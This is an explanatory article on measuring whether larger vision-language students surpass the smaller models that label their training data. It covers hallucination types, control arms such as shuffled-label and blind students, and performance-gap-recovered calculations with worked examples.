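# Measuring whether larger vision-language models surpass the smaller models that label their training data

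## What does it mean for a student to be better grounded than its labeler?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph, an answer to a question about a chart or a transcription of a scanned page. Training one requires many images paired with accurate text. Having people write that text is slow and expensive, so developers often use another model instead. The model that supplies the training text, or judgements about which text is better, is the labeler, and the model that learns from it is the student. The labeler is usually the more capable model, but sometimes it is the smaller one, and then it is unclear whether the student can become more faithful to images than its labeler.

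### What the models are made of

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A connector, also called a projector or merger, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then generates text from the question and the converted image. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the language model in Qwen2.5-VL, one of Alibaba's open models, handles the image vectors in its context the same way as text tokens, the word fragments it works on.

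The connector often compresses the image. In the newer Qwen3-VL, it merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 represents a whole image with 256 tokens (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). Even Qwen3.5, trained on interleaved text, images and video, still has a vision encoder that feeds the language model (*Ovis-Embedding*, 2026).

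When developers call one vision-language model larger than another, they mostly mean that its language model is larger. The Qwen3-VL family runs from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, while its vision encoder grows only from 300 million to 400 million. A 32-billion-parameter student from that family would have eight times as many parameters as a 4-billion-parameter labeler, but an encoder only a third larger. In the older Qwen2.5-VL, the 3B and 7B models have encoders of the same depth and width. So a much larger student may process images with an encoder similar to its labeler's, in which case most of any advantage it has must come from how its language model uses the visual information.

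### Hallucination

A vision-language model hallucinates when its text disagrees with the image. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) sorts these errors into three kinds, and most later work follows it. An object hallucination mentions something that is not in the image. An attribute hallucination gives a real object the wrong property, such as "a red car" when the car is blue. A relation hallucination gets the connection between objects wrong, such as a cat sitting on a table when it is under the table. Both examples come from *GLSim* (2025). The hallucination rate is the share of responses, or of mentioned objects, that the image contradicts. Such errors are dangerous in medical imaging and transport, two uses that *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) singles out.

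Researchers disagree about which part of the model causes object hallucination. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the parts of LLaVA, an open model family from 2023, one at a time. To isolate the language model, they replaced the image with a written list of the objects in it, then asked yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. The 13B version answered 99.67% of questions about randomly chosen objects correctly, compared with 91.33% when given the image. They also gave CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, a true and a false sentence about which object an image contained, and CLIP matched the image to the true one 83.33% of the time. They concluded that the language model is faithful and that the errors come from the encoder and the connector.

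Their results support this for object errors, but much less for attribute and relation errors. Even with attributes and relations written out in text, the 7B version correctly answered only 68.29% of the attribute questions and 63.2% of the relation questions. The relation score is lower than the 67.57% the same model scored from the image itself.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, attribute more of the failure to the language model. When a model answered wrongly, its attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each token, still concentrated in the deeper layers on the part of the image that held the answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with pictures such as three-legged animals: attention fell on the right place, but the model often answered from what it had memorised about the subject. Attention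 maps are weak evidence of what a model has extracted from a region. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a second result. When they highlighted the attended regions in the image and asked again, accuracy rose in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training.

When a student learns from a small labeler, it matters whether the student's grounding errors come from its vision encoder or its language model. If the student's visual tokens already contain the information and the language model fails to use it, even mediocre labels might be enough to teach the model to use it. If the encoder never captured the detail, training would have to change the encoder, and a labeler with the same kind of encoder may well have missed the detail too.

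### Two senses of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" in two ways. In work on hallucination, a caption is grounded if it mentions only what the image shows. In work on localization, a model grounds a phrase such as "the dog on the left" by returning a box or a point at the right place. The Qwen3-VL report uses the word in this second way.

A model can get better at locating objects without hallucinating fewer of them in its captions. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) trained several models with and without localization tasks and held everything else fixed. With Vicuna, a 7B language model, as the base, they first added the task of finding the region that a phrase describes, then added captions with box coordinates written into them. The second step raised the share of phrases that the model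 located correctly on RefCOCO, a standard localization test, from 61.89% to 73.66%. (A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.) The share of hallucinated objects in ordinary captions hardly changed. On Objects365, a large set of images with annotated objects, it was 12.44% with no localization training, 12.85% after the first step and 12.60% after the second.

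The individual captions show how this can happen. In one, the model drew an accurate box around a rhino but called it an elephant. In another, it invented a woman and drew a box for her. Geigle and colleagues trained on less data than most developers do and could not rule out an effect at a larger scale. Until someone shows such an effect, a student that draws boxes better than its labeler should not be assumed to describe images more faithfully. Anyone who claims that a student is better grounded should say which sense they mean, since the natural reading of the unqualified term is faithful description.

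### Why train a large model on a small model's labels?

One reason to label data with a smaller model is price. *MetaCaptioner* (2025) measured the average cost of captioning on 100 samples as $0.01 for an 8B model, $0.14 for a multi-step workflow that runs on a 72B model, and $1.47 for GPT-4.1, a proprietary OpenAI model. At web scale, such differences determine which models developers can afford to use. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) used an 8B model to write new captions for about 1.3 billion images. Similarly, the Qwen team fine-tuned a 32B model to write captions for training Qwen3-VL, whose largest version has 235 billion parameters. Whether that is a small model labeling for a large one depends on whether we count total or active parameters, because the 235B model activates only 22 billion for each token.

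Human labels are the obvious alternative, but they are also expensive. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid both human annotation and proprietary labelers. Its labeler checks the separate factual claims in several candidate responses to the same prompt, rather than writing captions. The student then learns to prefer the response with fewer rejected claims.

A student also learns from errors in its labels. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, trained one model on the recaptioned web images and an otherwise identical one on captions from a labeler they had tuned to hallucinate less. Only 33.79% of the captions the first model wrote were free of hallucination, against 73.87% for the second. The two training sets used different images, so the captions may not account for all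 of the gap. The labelers and students were also about the same size, 7B to 8B parameters, which leaves open whether a much larger student would have reproduced fewer of the errors.

The other reason to study small labelers concerns oversight of advanced AI. Developers shape today's models partly through human ratings, which works only while people can tell good output from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when people no longer can, using small models as a stand-in for the human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model generally outperformed the small one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. They argue that a large pretrained model already has good internal representations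 of the task, so the weak labels need only bring out what it has already learned.

How far a student surpasses its labeler depends heavily on the task. Burns and colleagues measure this by the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the labeler and a copy of the student trained on correct labels that the student closes. With GPT-4 as the student and a labeler at the level of GPT-2, the share was about half on language tasks. It was near zero on chess puzzles for the smallest labelers, and roughly a tenth on predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also on text, found a similar spread. With GPT-2 labeling for a larger model, one of the improved training methods from Burns and colleagues recovered 61% of the gap on science questions, 27% on a commonsense reading test and −11% on a set of yes-or-no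 questions, meaning that the student finished below its labeler on the last.

Theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) suggests that the student is limited by the quality of the labeler and by its own tendency to overfit to the labeler's mistakes if training runs too long. None of these experiments involved images. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) has since applied the idea to models that rate video quality, a task that is closer to describing what an image contains but still different.

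### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a photograph shows a grey cat lying under a wooden table, with one red mug on the table. Three models caption it. One is the untuned student, the larger model before it has learned from the labeler.

- Labeler: "A grey cat sits on a table beside a blue mug and a plate."
- Untuned student: "A grey cat sits on a table beside a red mug."
- Trained student: "A grey cat is on a wooden table with a red mug."

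The labeler's caption has three errors, one of each kind: the plate does not exist, the mug is not blue, and the cat is not on the table. Each of the student's captions gets only the cat's position wrong.

The student beats the labeler here, since it makes one error and the labeler makes three. But the labels didn't improve the student, which made the same error before training. We can't tell from these captions whether the student did as well as it would have with correct labels. To find out, we need a ceiling model, a copy of the same student trained on correct labels. If the ceiling model puts the cat under the table, the labeler's labels trained the student less well than correct labels would have. If it also puts the cat on the table, the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, but the labeler's labels still didn't improve it.

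(Counting errors has a loophole. "An animal indoors" contains none. A student that learns to say less will look better grounded on such a count, so the amount of correct detail has to be compared as well.)

Of the three claims, the first is the easiest to establish and the least informative, because a larger student may beat its labeler before any training. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in text, where prompting their largest models with five correctly answered examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. *MM-SeR* (2025) found that larger language models wrote better image captions after the same fine-tuning. But larger models are not always better. *Pretrained Image-Text Models are Secretly Video Captioners* (2025) found that a system with a 3B language model captioned videos better than one with a 7B model. In the LLaVA tests by Jing and colleagues, the 13B model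 beat the 7B model on randomly chosen objects, 91.33% to 87.42%, but lost on attributes, 55.99% to 64.67%, and on relations, 56.40% to 67.57%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the untuned student separately for each kind of error.

RLAIF-V shows that a student can improve by training on a labeler's outputs without surpassing the labeler, although in this case the labeler was the larger model, at 34B parameters to the student's 7B. On Object HalBench, which tests for imaginary objects in detailed image descriptions, training cut the share of the student's responses containing a hallucination from 54.5% to 10.5%, compared with 12.6% for the labeler. The student beat the labeler by only about two points, a much smaller difference than its 44-point improvement from training. On AMBER, a set of yes-or-no questions about image content, training raised the student's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.8%,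 still below the labeler's 81.4%.

Testing the third claim requires a standard for what good labels would give, and human labels can set that standard too low if they fit the student badly. When Yu and colleagues trained the same 7B model on an existing set of human corrections, it hallucinated in 28.5% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 10.1% when the 34B model labeled the same instructions. They attribute the gap to the fact that the human corrections were made to responses from other models, whose mistakes differed from those of the model in training.

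## Which models have to be trained and compared?

To measure how much a student gains from a weak labeler, an evaluator needs at least the three models that Burns and colleagues trained for each of their text tasks: a labeler fine-tuned on correct labels, a student fine-tuned on the labeler's labels for new examples, and a ceiling model. The evaluator runs all three on the same test and scores their answers against correct labels.

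The labeler has to label examples it did not train on, because it has partly fitted its training examples and would make fewer mistakes on them than it normally does. For text classification, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the labeler on one half and had it label the other. They also kept questions about the same passage in the same half. With images, the equivalent is to keep all the questions about one photograph in the same half.

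EleutherAI, a research group, later ran the same design on text tasks with a 0.5B labeler and an 8B student, which has 16 times as many parameters. It lists four sets of data: correct labels to train the labeler, the labeler's labels to train the student, more of the labeler's labels to decide when to stop training, and correct labels for the final test. Using correct labels to decide when to stop gives the student help that it wouldn't have if the labeler were the only source of labels. On the text classification tasks of Burns and colleagues, this raised the performance gap recovered by about 10 percentage points. An evaluator who saves several versions of a vision-language student and reports the one with the lowest hallucination rate makes the same mistake.

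Vision-language projects can use a finished model as the labeler instead of training one, as Yu and colleagues did in RLAIF-V. But a finished model may already have been trained on the same images with human captions, in which case its labels for those images will be better than its labels for new ones.

The ceiling model should go through every training step that the student does. Burns and colleagues gave their reward models (models that predict which response people prefer) an extra round of training on unlabeled conversations, and they included the ceiling model because the training helped both it and the student. With captions, a ceiling model trained on one-line human captions will differ from a student trained on long machine captions in more than accuracy. Having people correct the labeler's captions instead of writing new ones would remove most of the differences unrelated to accuracy.

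### Four more arms

An arm of the experiment is one model trained under one set of conditions. Burns and colleagues mostly started from models that had only been pretrained, but a vision-language student can usually describe images before the experiment begins. Four more arms help separate what the student could already do from what the labeler taught it.

| Arm | Labels | If it scores as well as the student |
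|---|---|---|
| Untuned student | None | Training on the labeler's output added nothing |
| Self-labeling student | Its own | The student did not need the smaller labeler |
| Shuffled-label student | The labeler's, in random order | The content of the labels did not matter |
| Blind student | The labeler's, with the images hidden in training | The student learned from text alone |

**Untuned student.** Burns and colleagues' chess models had seen many games in pretraining, and some students with much weaker labelers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning. These students probably still outperformed their labelers, as nearly all the students in that work did, so comparing them only with their labelers could have missed that training made them worse.

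Bad prompting can also make the untuned student look worse than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of text models, reports that one Qwen base model did much worse on maths problems when the prompt used the official chat format. Some of what looks like learning may then be the model adapting to the format. The untuned student should therefore get the prompt that works best for it, which the evaluator can choose on separate data.

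A **self-labeling student** writes its own captions, or judges its own responses, and then trains on the result. If this works as well as training on the smaller model's labels, the gain came from the procedure. Self-labeling can work well. After Yu and colleagues' 12B model trained on its own labels, the share of its image descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. Their other main student, a different model with 7B parameters, had a larger labeler, so the results don't show how it would have done with its own judgements.

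EleutherAI tried something similar in text. After training the student, the team had it relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. Performance did not consistently improve. A proper self-labeling arm takes its labels from the untuned student, but EleutherAI's student had already learned from the labeler before it relabeled anything.

For captioning, the **shuffled-label student** is trained on images paired with captions the labeler wrote for other images. It can still learn how the labeler writes and which objects are common in photographs, but the captions give it almost no information about the images they are paired with. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used this kind of control in text, running its whole training procedure on permuted labels.

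The simplest control for preference pairs picks the "better" response at random, as *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) did with text models. For a related experiment with random scores, the same paper suggests a more closely matched control, which shuffles the real scores among responses to the same prompt. Shuffling preserves the spread of scores and the number of ties, so the real-score and shuffled-score arms differ only in which response gets which score.

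In the one vision-language experiment here, training on random signals had almost no effect. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trained 2B and 8B models with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The 2B model's caption score on COCO, a standard image dataset, was 21.54 before training, 21.38 after training on random rewards and 38.39 after training on the real ones. The 8B model showed the same pattern.

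Results for text models are less consistent. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more generally that random rewards can strengthen useful behavior that a model can already produce from its input.

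A student trained on shuffled labels is a useful control when a small model labels data for a large one, because the large student is likely to have abilities that it doesn't show by default. If the shuffled-label student improves, its gain has to be subtracted from that of the student trained on the original labels, and only the remainder can be attributed to the labeler.

Another control randomly flips some labels in a correct set until the set is as inaccurate as the labeler's. It tests whether the kind of mistake matters as well as the number, but it can't replace a real labeler. Burns and colleagues found that a student could score far above the accuracy of its labels when the errors were random, but improved little when the labeler's errors were easy to imitate. The kind of error also matters in preference training. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), flipping 10% of preference labels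 at random lowered a 2.8B text model's reward accuracy only from 63.3% to 62.3%, while flipping 10% based on response length lowered it to 51.7%.

**Blind student.** A student can also improve on visual questions without getting better at using images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewarded vision-language models for correct answers but trained them without visual information. When tested with real images, the 3B model showed about half the gain that training with images gave, and the 7B model showed nearly four fifths.

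*SeePhys Pro* (2026) found similar gains on physics problems that need a diagram. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted text from the training problems, which suggests that the models were learning from the wording and typical answers. Neither experiment used labels from a smaller model, but such labels would carry similar regularities.

The blind arm doesn't always gain. On a task of finding a target in a crowded scene, Ye and colleagues raised a 7B model's accuracy from 0.425 to 0.875 by training with images, while training on plain gray images gave essentially none of that improvement. Comparing against a blind arm can therefore separate gains that depend on the images from gains that don't.

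A check that takes less compute is to hide the images at test time. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), training raised an 8B model's accuracy by 4.8 points when it was tested with the video frames in order, and by 10.5 points when it was tested with no frames. Much of what the model learned evidently didn't depend on the video.

### Answers and preferences

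The labeler can supply answers or preferences, and the student learns differently from each. With answers, the labeler writes a caption and training makes that exact text more probable:

loss = −log π(y | x)

Here x is the image and prompt, y is the labeler's text, and π is the probability the student gives that text. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should copy the labeler perfectly, and so recover none of the gap. In practice it can do better because training is short and, they suggest, because some of the labeler's mistakes are hard to imitate.

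Captions also carry less information than the labels in most of those text experiments. There the labeler gave a probability for each of two possible answers, so the student could learn from cases where the labeler was unsure. A caption leaves out that uncertainty, so a plate the labeler was unsure about is described as confidently as an obvious cat.

With preferences, the labeler compares responses and the student learns from preference pairs. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair is

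loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the student from before training. σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the student may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the student makes y⁺ more likely, relative to where it began, than it makes y⁻. None of the text has to come from the labeler.

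### How RLAIF-V makes and uses preference labels

RLAIF-V is the most detailed example of preference labeling for grounding. Each round of it runs as follows:

1. The student responds to the same image and prompt several times, with the same settings and different random seeds.
2. A text model splits each response into atomic claims, leaving out opinions. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama 3 model to do this, using examples from the 70B version.
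3. The text model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The labeler looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". It rejects the claim if "no" is more probable.
5. Each response gets a score equal to minus the number of rejected claims. Two responses with different scores can form a preference pair, with at most two pairs for each prompt.
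6. The student trains on the pairs with DPO.

The trained student then generates the responses for the next round. Yu and colleagues ran four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. They repeated the process because the student's responses change as it trains, so the first round's pairs gradually stop resembling its current responses.

The procedure samples both responses in a pair under the same conditions so that they share a style and differ mainly in content. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing the preferred responses with ones that people had corrected. The corrected responses were more accurate, but the student trained on them hallucinated in 25.7% of its image descriptions, compared with 10.1% under the original procedure. They suspect that the student learned superficial differences between human and machine writing.

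Splitting responses into claims makes the labeler's job easier. When the labeler gave each response a single overall score instead, human evaluators agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% for the claim-by-claim method. (Agreement here means that the preferred response was at least as good as the other, so ties counted in the labeler's favour.)

Counting rejected claims favours short responses, since a response with fewer claims has fewer to reject. To counter this, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs whose preferred response was too short, until the average difference in length was under one word. A student might still learn to omit low-confidence claims, which would reduce hallucination without improving its visual perception. A blind arm, in which the student trains on the same pairs with the images hidden, would help to detect this.

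The photograph of the grey cat under the table, with a red mug on top, shows what the labels can and can't teach. Suppose the student writes three responses:

- A: "A grey cat sits on a table beside a red mug."
- B: "A grey cat sits on a table beside a red mug and a plate."
- C: "A grey cat lies under a table with a red mug on it."

C is entirely correct, A wrongly puts the cat on the table, and B makes the same mistake and mentions a plate that isn't there. Suppose the labeler correctly rejects the plate but wrongly believes that the cat is on the table. It rejects nothing in A, one claim in B and one in C. The student correctly learns to prefer A to B but also learns to prefer A to C, which is wrong. B and C tie, so they don't form a pair. If the student had never written anything like C, no pair could have taught it where the cat was, however good the labeler.

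In the two main RLAIF-V setups, a 34B model labels for a 7B student and a 12B model labels for itself. The test with a "smaller labeler" still uses a 12B model to label for the 7B student. None of these has a labeler smaller than its student. The procedure would run unchanged with a 4B labeler and a 32B student, but these results don't show how well it would work.

### What it means to surpass a labeler that only ranks

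A student that learns from the labeler's answers can surpass the labeler only by departing from its training text. A student that learns from the labeler's preferences writes the responses itself, so it can end up describing images better than the labeler does while agreeing with all of the labeler's rankings. Checking a claim is often easier than writing a caption, so a small model that writes poor captions may still be a useful judge.

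Evaluators who use preference labels should measure both the quality of the labeler's own captions and how often it judges individual claims correctly. They should also test the untuned student's judgments on the same claims. If the student is already the better judge, the self-labeling arm is the baseline to beat, and the smaller labeler's main advantage may be its lower price.

Burns and colleagues avoided this complication in their preference experiments because their labeler and student were both reward models, whose scores could be compared directly. They did not go on to train a model to write responses that the student rates highly.

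Studies of text models that train a larger student on a smaller model's labels often compare the student with something other than its labeler. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used models as small as 125 million parameters to rank pairs of responses for training students of up to 7 billion. They scored each student by how often a separate reward model preferred its response to the one it gave before preference training. This measures improvement from training, not whether the student surpassed the labeler.

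They included a good ceiling arm, in which the student trains on the same pairs with human labels. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences between chatbot responses, students trained on the small models' labels did better than those trained on human labels, both on the harmlessness comparisons and on harmlessness and helpfulness combined. These results come from single runs, and the arms differed in more than their preference labels. Before preference training, each student learned to write the responses that its own labels marked as better, so the students began preference training from different models. The text experiments in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* avoid this by starting every DPO arm from one shared model.

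Giving every arm the same pairs is harder in RLAIF-V, because each student writes its own responses, so the pairs differ between arms after the first round. A human-label ceiling would need people to judge new responses in every round. An evaluator could instead compare all the arms after a single round, when they can still share responses. That would also save computing time. For the 7B student, Yu and colleagues spent 48 hours collecting data and 6 hours training on it.

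## How is the performance gap recovered computed for grounding?

Once the labeler, the student and the ceiling model have taken the same test, an evaluator can combine their scores into one number. The usual choice is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced for their text tasks:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

The denominator is the gap between the labeler and the ceiling model, and the numerator is how much of that gap the student has closed. A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as it would have with correct labels, and 0 means that it does no better than its labeler. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its labeler, and above 1 if it beats the ceiling model. Students do sometimes beat the ceiling model slightly. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of text reward models, students trained with the paper's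 own method on a weaker model's labels scored on average 0.11 points higher than the same models trained on correct labels.

A student that copies its labeler perfectly gets a PGR of 0, but so does one that fixes ten of the labeler's mistakes and makes ten new ones. A PGR of 0 therefore doesn't show that the student copied its labeler. With preference labels, the student isn't trained on the labeler's captions, so 0 only means that the two models describe images about equally well.

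### Hallucination rates

The same formula works for hallucination rates, where lower is better, because both differences switch sign and the minus signs cancel. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on weak-to-strong generalization, writes PGR in terms of error this way, as (labeler − student) / (labeler − ceiling). Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same nonzero constant, also leaves PGR unchanged, so an evaluator can use either the share of captions with a hallucination or the share without one.

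Other changes of scale do affect the PGR, such as counting errors by caption instead of by claim. Suppose the labeler gets 30% of its atomic claims wrong, the student 20% and the ceiling model 10%. The PGR is then 0.5 when counted by claim. If every caption contains five claims and errors fall on them independently, the share of captions with at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the share of wrong claims. This share is 83% for the labeler, 67% for the student and 41% for the ceiling model, so the PGR falls to 0.38. Evaluators should therefore choose the unit before they see the results, or report both.

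The same problem arises when groups use different metrics. Burns and colleagues computed PGR from accuracy on their classification tasks, while EleutherAI computed it from ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Their values aren't directly comparable, even on the datasets both groups used.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by writing shorter captions, so it helps to compute a second PGR from the number of correct details per caption. If the labeler gives 6 correct details per caption, the student 5 and the ceiling model 9, the second PGR is −0.33, even if the first is high.

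### When the untuned student is already ahead

PGR leaves out the untuned student. Suppose four models caption the same images, with these hallucination rates:

- labeler: 30%
- untuned student: 18%
- trained student: 20%
- ceiling model: 10%

The PGR is (30 − 20) / (30 − 10) = 0.5, about what Burns and colleagues got on language tasks with GPT-4 as the student. The untuned student scores 0.6 by the same formula, so training on the labeler's output made the student worse, which the PGR of 0.5 doesn't show on its own.

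Training gain recovered measures the student from where it started:

training gain recovered = (student − untuned student) / (ceiling − untuned student)

In the example, this is (18 − 20) / (18 − 10) = −0.25. The student did worse than the smaller model that labeled its data, by a quarter of the amount that training on correct labels would have improved on that model.

Both scores use the student's shortfall from the ceiling model, which is 10 points. PGR divides it by the labeler's shortfall of 20 points, so 1 − PGR = 10/20. Training gain recovered divides it by the untuned student's shortfall of 8 points, so one minus that score is 10/8. As long as the student is short of the ceiling, training gain recovered is lower than PGR whenever the untuned student beats the labeler, which is quite likely when the student is much larger than the labeler.

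Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) use the same calculation in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, where they call it the supervision gap recovered. They trained text models on easy questions, such as high school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. Their ceiling was the same model trained on hard questions, and their baseline was the same model with no training on the task. They chose that baseline because a large model with no training on the task can far outperform a smaller trained one, as they saw in their own experiments. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The training labels were correct, though, so the result doesn't indicate how much a student would gain from labels that include a weak labeler's mistakes.

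*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) studies text students that learn from a better teacher, and it defines a similarly named score, "gap recovery", differently, with the untuned student at 0 and the teacher at 1. In the example above, gap recovery is (18 − 20) / (18 − 30) = 0.17. The score is positive because the student moved toward its labeler, even though this made the student worse.

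| Score | 0 means the student equals | 1 means the student equals | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | The labeler | The ceiling model | 0.50 |
| Training gain recovered | The untuned student | The ceiling model | −0.25 |
| Gap recovery | The untuned student | The labeler | 0.17 |
| Relative reduction | The untuned student | A model that never hallucinates | −0.11 |

Most papers on hallucination use the form in the last row, often without a ceiling model in the experiment. For example, Yu and colleagues report that RLAIF-V cut object hallucination by 80.7% in their 7B student, which learned from a larger labeler. They calculate this as (54.5 − 10.5) / 54.5.

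*Discrepancies are Virtue* also considers whether the correct labels used to fine-tune the labeler would have been better used to fine-tune the student directly. Its outperforming ratio divides the error of a student fine-tuned on those labels by the error of the student that learned from the labeler. A ratio below 1 means that direct fine-tuning gave a lower error, and it would also have taken less computing. In a grounding experiment where the labeler was trained on 2,000 human-checked captions, the extra arm is the large model trained on the same 2,000.

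None of these ratios can rank students with different ceilings. Suppose the labeler has a hallucination rate of 30%. A student with a rate of 20% and a ceiling of 10% gets a PGR of 0.5. A larger student with a rate of 18% and a ceiling of 4% gets 0.46, although it hallucinates less. So when PGR falls as students grow, as Burns and colleagues found on chess puzzles, the students' own scores also need checking.

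### A worked example with real models

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, report every score that the two formulas need but compute neither ratio. In their localization task, the model is given a photograph and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt" and has to mark the pixels of the person or object the phrase refers to. They test on RefCOCO and measure cIoU, which is the total area where the predicted and true masks overlap, summed over all test examples, divided by the total area covered by either mask, summed the same way.

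The student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has no component for drawing masks. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki derive a mask by comparing each visual token in the last layer with the direction that represents the phrase in the model's output vocabulary. The similarities form a heatmap, and the mask consists of the pixels whose values are more than one standard deviation above the average for that image.

The student's training adds a loss that pulls the visual tokens inside the object toward the word's direction and pushes the others away. This requires a mask for every training example. One arm uses the dataset's own masks, and another uses masks from SAM3-I, a specialised segmentation model that follows written instructions. SAM3-I is not used when the student is tested.

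| Model | RefCOCO cIoU |
|---|---|
| Untuned student | 66.2 |
| Student after text training only, no masks | 66.8 |
| Student trained on SAM3-I's masks | 69.6 |
| Labeler (SAM3-I) | 71.7 |
| Ceiling model (student trained on correct masks) | 73.4 |

PGR = (69.6 − 71.7) / (73.4 − 71.7) = −2.1 / 1.7 ≈ −1.2

Training gain recovered = (69.6 − 66.2) / (73.4 − 66.2) = 3.4 / 7.2 ≈ 0.47

Training on SAM3-I's masks improved the student almost half as much as training on correct masks did, but the student still scored below SAM3-I. A report that gave only that ratio or only the PGR would mislead. The PGR of −1.2 also makes the loss look worse than it is. The student trails SAM3-I by 2.1 points, and the PGR divides that gap by the ceiling model's lead over SAM3-I, which is smaller.

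The text training taught the model to write out the object's box coordinates, but the paper describes only the masks as coming from SAM3-I. If the boxes were the dataset's own, the student in the SAM3-I arm also trained on some correct labels. The effect is probably small, since text training alone added 0.6 points. Using 66.8 instead of 66.2 as the starting score gives a training gain recovered of 0.42.

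SAM3-I beats the untuned student by 5.5 points, so this isn't a case of a weaker model teaching a stronger one. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki don't give SAM3-I's size, but it would be the stronger model on this task even if it were tiny. For a localization experiment, the labeler's test score is a better guide to whether it is weak than its parameter count.

Even that comparison depends on how the evaluator gets masks out of the student. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also tried drawing a box around the brightest part of the heatmap and passing it to SAM2, a segmentation model that traced the object's outline. The untuned student then scored 77.4, well ahead of SAM3-I, and the ceiling model scored 82.7. They don't report a score under this method for the student trained on SAM3-I's masks, so we can't compute its PGR. The gap in the denominator would have been 11 points instead of 1.7, but every student's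 score would have been partly due to SAM2.

### Small gaps make the ratio unstable

A PGR divides by the gap between the ceiling model and the labeler, so a small gap magnifies every error in the scores. Suppose the labeler hallucinates in 14% of captions, the ceiling model in 12% and the student in 13%, which gives a PGR of 0.5. With 500 test images, the standard error of a 13% rate is about 1.5 points (√(0.13 × 0.87 / 500) = 0.015). If the student's true rate is 11.5%, its PGR is 1.25, and if it is 14.5%, its PGR is −0.25. We can't tell from this test whether the student is worse than its labeler or better than the ceiling model, even if the other two scores are exact.

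In its text-model experiments, EleutherAI dropped four of 25 datasets because the labeler, the student and the ceiling model all had an AUC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. It also cut some extremely low PGRs off one of its plots. A tiny gap on one error type can dominate the mean. If a student gets 0.5 on object errors, 0.6 on attribute errors and −4 on relation errors because the relation gap was tiny, the mean is −0.97. The median, which Burns and colleagues report across their 22 language datasets, would be 0.5 here. Dividing the sum of the three numerators by the sum of the three denominators also works, provided all three scores are on the same scale.

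A paired bootstrap shows how uncertain a particular PGR is:

1. Run the labeler, the untuned student, the trained student and the ceiling model on the same N images, and save each model's result for each image.
2. Draw N images at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Use the same draw for all four models.
3. Compute the four scores from the drawn images, then the plain differences between them, the PGR and the training gain recovered.
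4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each quantity is its interval.
5. Count the draws in which the ceiling model failed to beat the labeler.

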